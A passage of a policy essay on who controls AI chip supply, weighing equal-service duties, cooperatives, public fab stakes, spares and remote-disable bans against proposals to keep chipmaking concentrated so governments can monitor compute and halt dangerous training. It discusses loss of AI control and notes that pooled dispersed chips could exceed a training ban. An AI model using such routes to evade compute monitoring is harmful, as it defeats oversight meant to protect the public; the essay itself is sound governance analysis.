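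The January 2026 export rule has similar supply conditions. Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China*, quote Senator Elizabeth Warren as saying that a good-faith reading would allow no H200 sales to China while "U.S. companies, startups, and universities wait in line". Blocking those sales would shorten the wait for American buyers, but it would not give universities priority over hyperscalers.

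### A duty to serve everyone

A legislature could require chip suppliers to treat customers equally, whether or not they export. The Communications Act of 1934 requires telephone companies to serve anyone who makes a reasonable request and forbids unreasonable discrimination in their charges and service. In 1996 American regulators ordered electricity companies to carry other sellers' power over their lines on the same terms they gave themselves. A similar rule for chips could cover a cloud company that sells some of its accelerators and keeps the rest, which ordinary antitrust law would rarely do.

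Treating all buyers equally does not help small owners much when everyone is waiting for chips. During the natural gas shortages of the 1970s, American regulators told pipelines to cut off large industrial users among the first and homes and small businesses last. A similar rule for chips would reduce large buyers' supply only slightly. If small orders made up 3% of demand and supply fell 10% short, filling every small order would increase the large buyers' shortfall from 10% to 10.3%.

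The regulator would need to stop hyperscalers from placing small orders through shell companies. It would also need to avoid setting chip prices so low that they discourage new fabs, as federal limits on the price of natural gas discouraged drilling and helped cause those shortages. A designer bound by the duty could share out only the chips it could get from Taiwan and South Korea.

### Pooled orders

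Small owners could also pool their money and order as one customer, without waiting for a new law. If 100,000 households each paid for one B200 in advance, they would have about $3.2 billion. That would make them a serious customer, but it is only about 3% of the roughly $100 billion in supply commitments Nvidia had in April 2026. They could enforce their contract in court, although the court might award them money rather than chips.

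COVAX, a scheme that pooled countries' orders for Covid-19 vaccines, had the same problem on a larger scale. It hoped to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than half. Rich countries had signed their own contracts early, and India restricted vaccine exports in March 2021, which held up doses from one of COVAX's main suppliers. A chip cooperative could reduce these risks by ordering years ahead from suppliers in several countries, if its members were willing to pay deposits that early.

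### Public stakes in fabs

Owning part of a chipmaker does not automatically give the owner any chips. The US government paid $8.9 billion for about 10% of Intel, mostly with money it had already awarded the company as grants. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) shows that the government must usually vote with Intel's board. The government can buy up to 240.5 million more shares within five years, but only if Intel's stake in its own foundry business falls below 51%. In announcing the deal, Intel described the government's stake as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights.

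The option could deter Intel from selling its foundry, but the agreement has no article on who gets Intel's output. About $3.2 billion of the money was for Secure Enclave, a programme to make advanced chips for the US government, which comes closer to reserving supply than the shares do. Intel warned investors that laws and regulations give the government substantial powers over the company. A cooperative with 10% of the shares would not have those powers.

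Even owners who negotiate a claim on output can lose it. In the 1970s Iran lent France about $1 billion for a uranium enrichment plant and acquired an indirect 10% stake, with a right to 10% of the output. After the 1979 revolution, the new Iranian government cancelled the arrangement but later demanded the uranium, which France refused to deliver. In a 1991 settlement, Iran got money back but no enriched uranium. Small owners with a reserved share of a fab in Arizona would similarly depend on the US government to let their chips be delivered.

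### Public machines, spares and switches

Governments can buy large computers and reserve time on them for people who could not afford their own. LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, belongs to a European public body and a group of countries that divide its time according to what they paid, with up to a fifth set aside for industry. This protects users from being priced out, but LUMI's chips were a one-time purchase, and it fell from the world's third-fastest supercomputer in June 2022 to the ninth-fastest three years later. To hold its position, a public programme would need a budget that grew with the world's compute.

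Stockpiles work better for goods that hold their value in storage than for AI chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for member states whose suppliers cut them off, and the fuel will still be useful in decades. AI chips improve so fast that a chip stored for three years offers less than half the computing power that the same money would then buy.

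Spares make more sense because they keep existing machines working. At the 9% yearly failure rate of Meta's H100s, an owner would need about 45 spares to keep 100 chips running for five years without repairs or new supplies. Those spares would raise the cost of the hardware by nearly half. Several owners could share a smaller reserve if they could still get some repairs done.

Small owners would also need a ban on remote disabling, since neither new chips nor spares would help if the manufacturer could switch them all off. Oregon's 2024 repair law forbids makers of many electronic products from using software to block independent replacement parts. An American model law on software contracts originally let sellers disable a customer's software remotely after giving notice. Its drafters banned the practice in 2002, but only two states adopted the law.

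For AI chips, a ban would need independent inspectors who could examine the signed firmware, and owners would need a right to refuse updates. The ban would also remove a useful defence against theft. In 2022, a dealer remotely locked its farm machinery after it was stolen by Russian troops in Ukraine. A government that passed the ban could later repeal it, although it would then have to get the restriction onto chips that owners already held.

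### The case for keeping chipmaking concentrated

People who want governments to be able to stop dangerous AI worry instead that chip supply will become less concentrated. In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett calls the concentrated supply chain a "governance asset" that governments should preserve. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but a few can run the finished model. Since nobody can reliably prove that every copy of a model is gone, Barnett argues that governments have to prevent dangerous models from being trained, which requires knowing where large numbers of chips are.

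Barnett would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, and keep it out of countries unlikely to accept future inspections, so that new chips keep coming from a few factories that governments can watch. Governments would also limit direct sales to small buyers and promote cloud access instead, which is almost the opposite of reserving chips for those buyers. Barnett also considers national stockpiles a danger, because a state that expected a ban might use its stockpile to keep unmonitored compute. Barnett wants governments to act early because nobody knows in advance how much spread would make control impossible.

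*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains why tracking chip production matters more as AI improves. Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. If better algorithms let smaller clusters train dangerous models, searching for hidden clusters will stop working first, while tracking each chip from the factory could still work. Governments could also halt production as a last resort, because only a handful of plants would have to close. Of the eight proposed agreements the paper compares, six would track chip production and two would cap it. The analysis covers only technical feasibility, not legal or political obstacles.

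One of those proposals, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), would have the United States and China lead a coalition against building AI far more capable than humans. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility, but small owners could keep clusters up to that size elsewhere.

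At half their rated 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would take about 15 days to perform 10²² operations and four years to perform 10²⁴. They have enough memory to run a model with a trillion weights, so a clinic or newspaper could run a private assistant. But the draft also limits memory, and the memory limit alone would allow an owner only four of Nvidia's Rubin chips. The draft counts chips that are "networked to perform workloads together" as one cluster, so it could cover a network such as Gonka even if every member owned only one chip.

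A cooperative could still own a larger cluster in a monitored building, but it would have less independence there. Koopmanschap and Barten consider monitored sites secure partly because an operator can cut the power to every chip from a single point, and a ruler could use the same control to silence the cooperative.

The two sides also measure chips differently. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's compute. The share matters more for checking a ruler. Dispersed owners with 1% of the compute sold by the end of 2025 would have far too little to resist a ruler who controlled the rest. But if they connected their 200,000 H100-equivalents in well-run data centres, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in about three hours, which would be enough to break a ban.

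Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement creates some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built a superintelligence it controlled might put that power in the hands of one to ten people. They believe that narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries would reduce the risk. Their argument is strong if the agreement binds the governments that run it in practice. If a government kept a secret programme while inspectors removed everyone else's chips, the agreement would help create the monopoly it was meant to prevent.

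Which danger matters more depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. Scher and colleagues start from estimates of around a 10% chance of human extinction. Someone who accepts that figure has good reason to give up some protection against tyranny, while someone who thinks a coup is much more likely than a loss of control would want to keep more chips out of any government's reach.

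### Dividing control

Some proposals would keep chipmaking concentrated but prevent any one party from controlling it. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would initially form an executive council that could act only if both agreed. Each could veto decisions by the agreement's technical body. A training run large enough to need monitoring would require written approval from both countries' inspectors.

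This would protect the two countries from each other better than it would protect small owners from them. No owner would have a seat on the council, and the two governments could agree to lower the limit of 16 chips. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could also act alone to lower it for 30 days, after which the change would need the council's approval.

When several bodies share control over chip deliveries, a small owner's supply depends on what happens if they disagree. Suppose there are three bodies, and each has an independent 10% chance of wanting to cut off a particular cooperative. If all three must agree to stop a delivery, the chance of a cut-off is 0.1%. If all three must approve each delivery, the chance is about 27%. A supply guarantee should therefore let deliveries continue unless all the bodies object. People trying to prevent dangerous AI would want any one body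 to be able to stop a delivery, because a single warning might be right.

A jointly owned fab could give cooperatives a vote and a share of the output. Its model could be Urenco, the uranium enrichment company that grew out of a 1970 agreement between Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany to develop the technology together. A committee of the three governments still oversees Urenco and must decide unanimously. The arrangement has lasted more than 50 years, although it did not stop A.Q. Khan from taking centrifuge designs from a Dutch subcontractor to Pakistan in the 1970s. The host country could still seize a jointly owned fab or cut off its electricity, so two fabs in rival countries would be safer than one.

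Control can also be divided within a country. The AI OVERWATCH Act would do this by giving Congress the same power to review chip exports that it has over arms sales. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) notes that none of the about 300 resolutions members have introduced against arms sales has succeeded. Informal holds have mattered more, because the State Department generally does not proceed with a sale while a senior member of a relevant committee objects. Both are ways to block sales, but small owners would need a rule that prevented officials from cutting off domestic supply without prior approval from Congress or a court.

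Scher and Thiergart suggest developing chips that can run models but not train them. Governments could guarantee small owners a share of these chips and keep training chips in monitored data centres under joint control. This compromise might satisfy more of the people worried about dangerous AI, and it would protect private use of existing models. However, owners would depend on others to train new models, and they could still use their guaranteed chips to run a dangerous model whose weights had already leaked.
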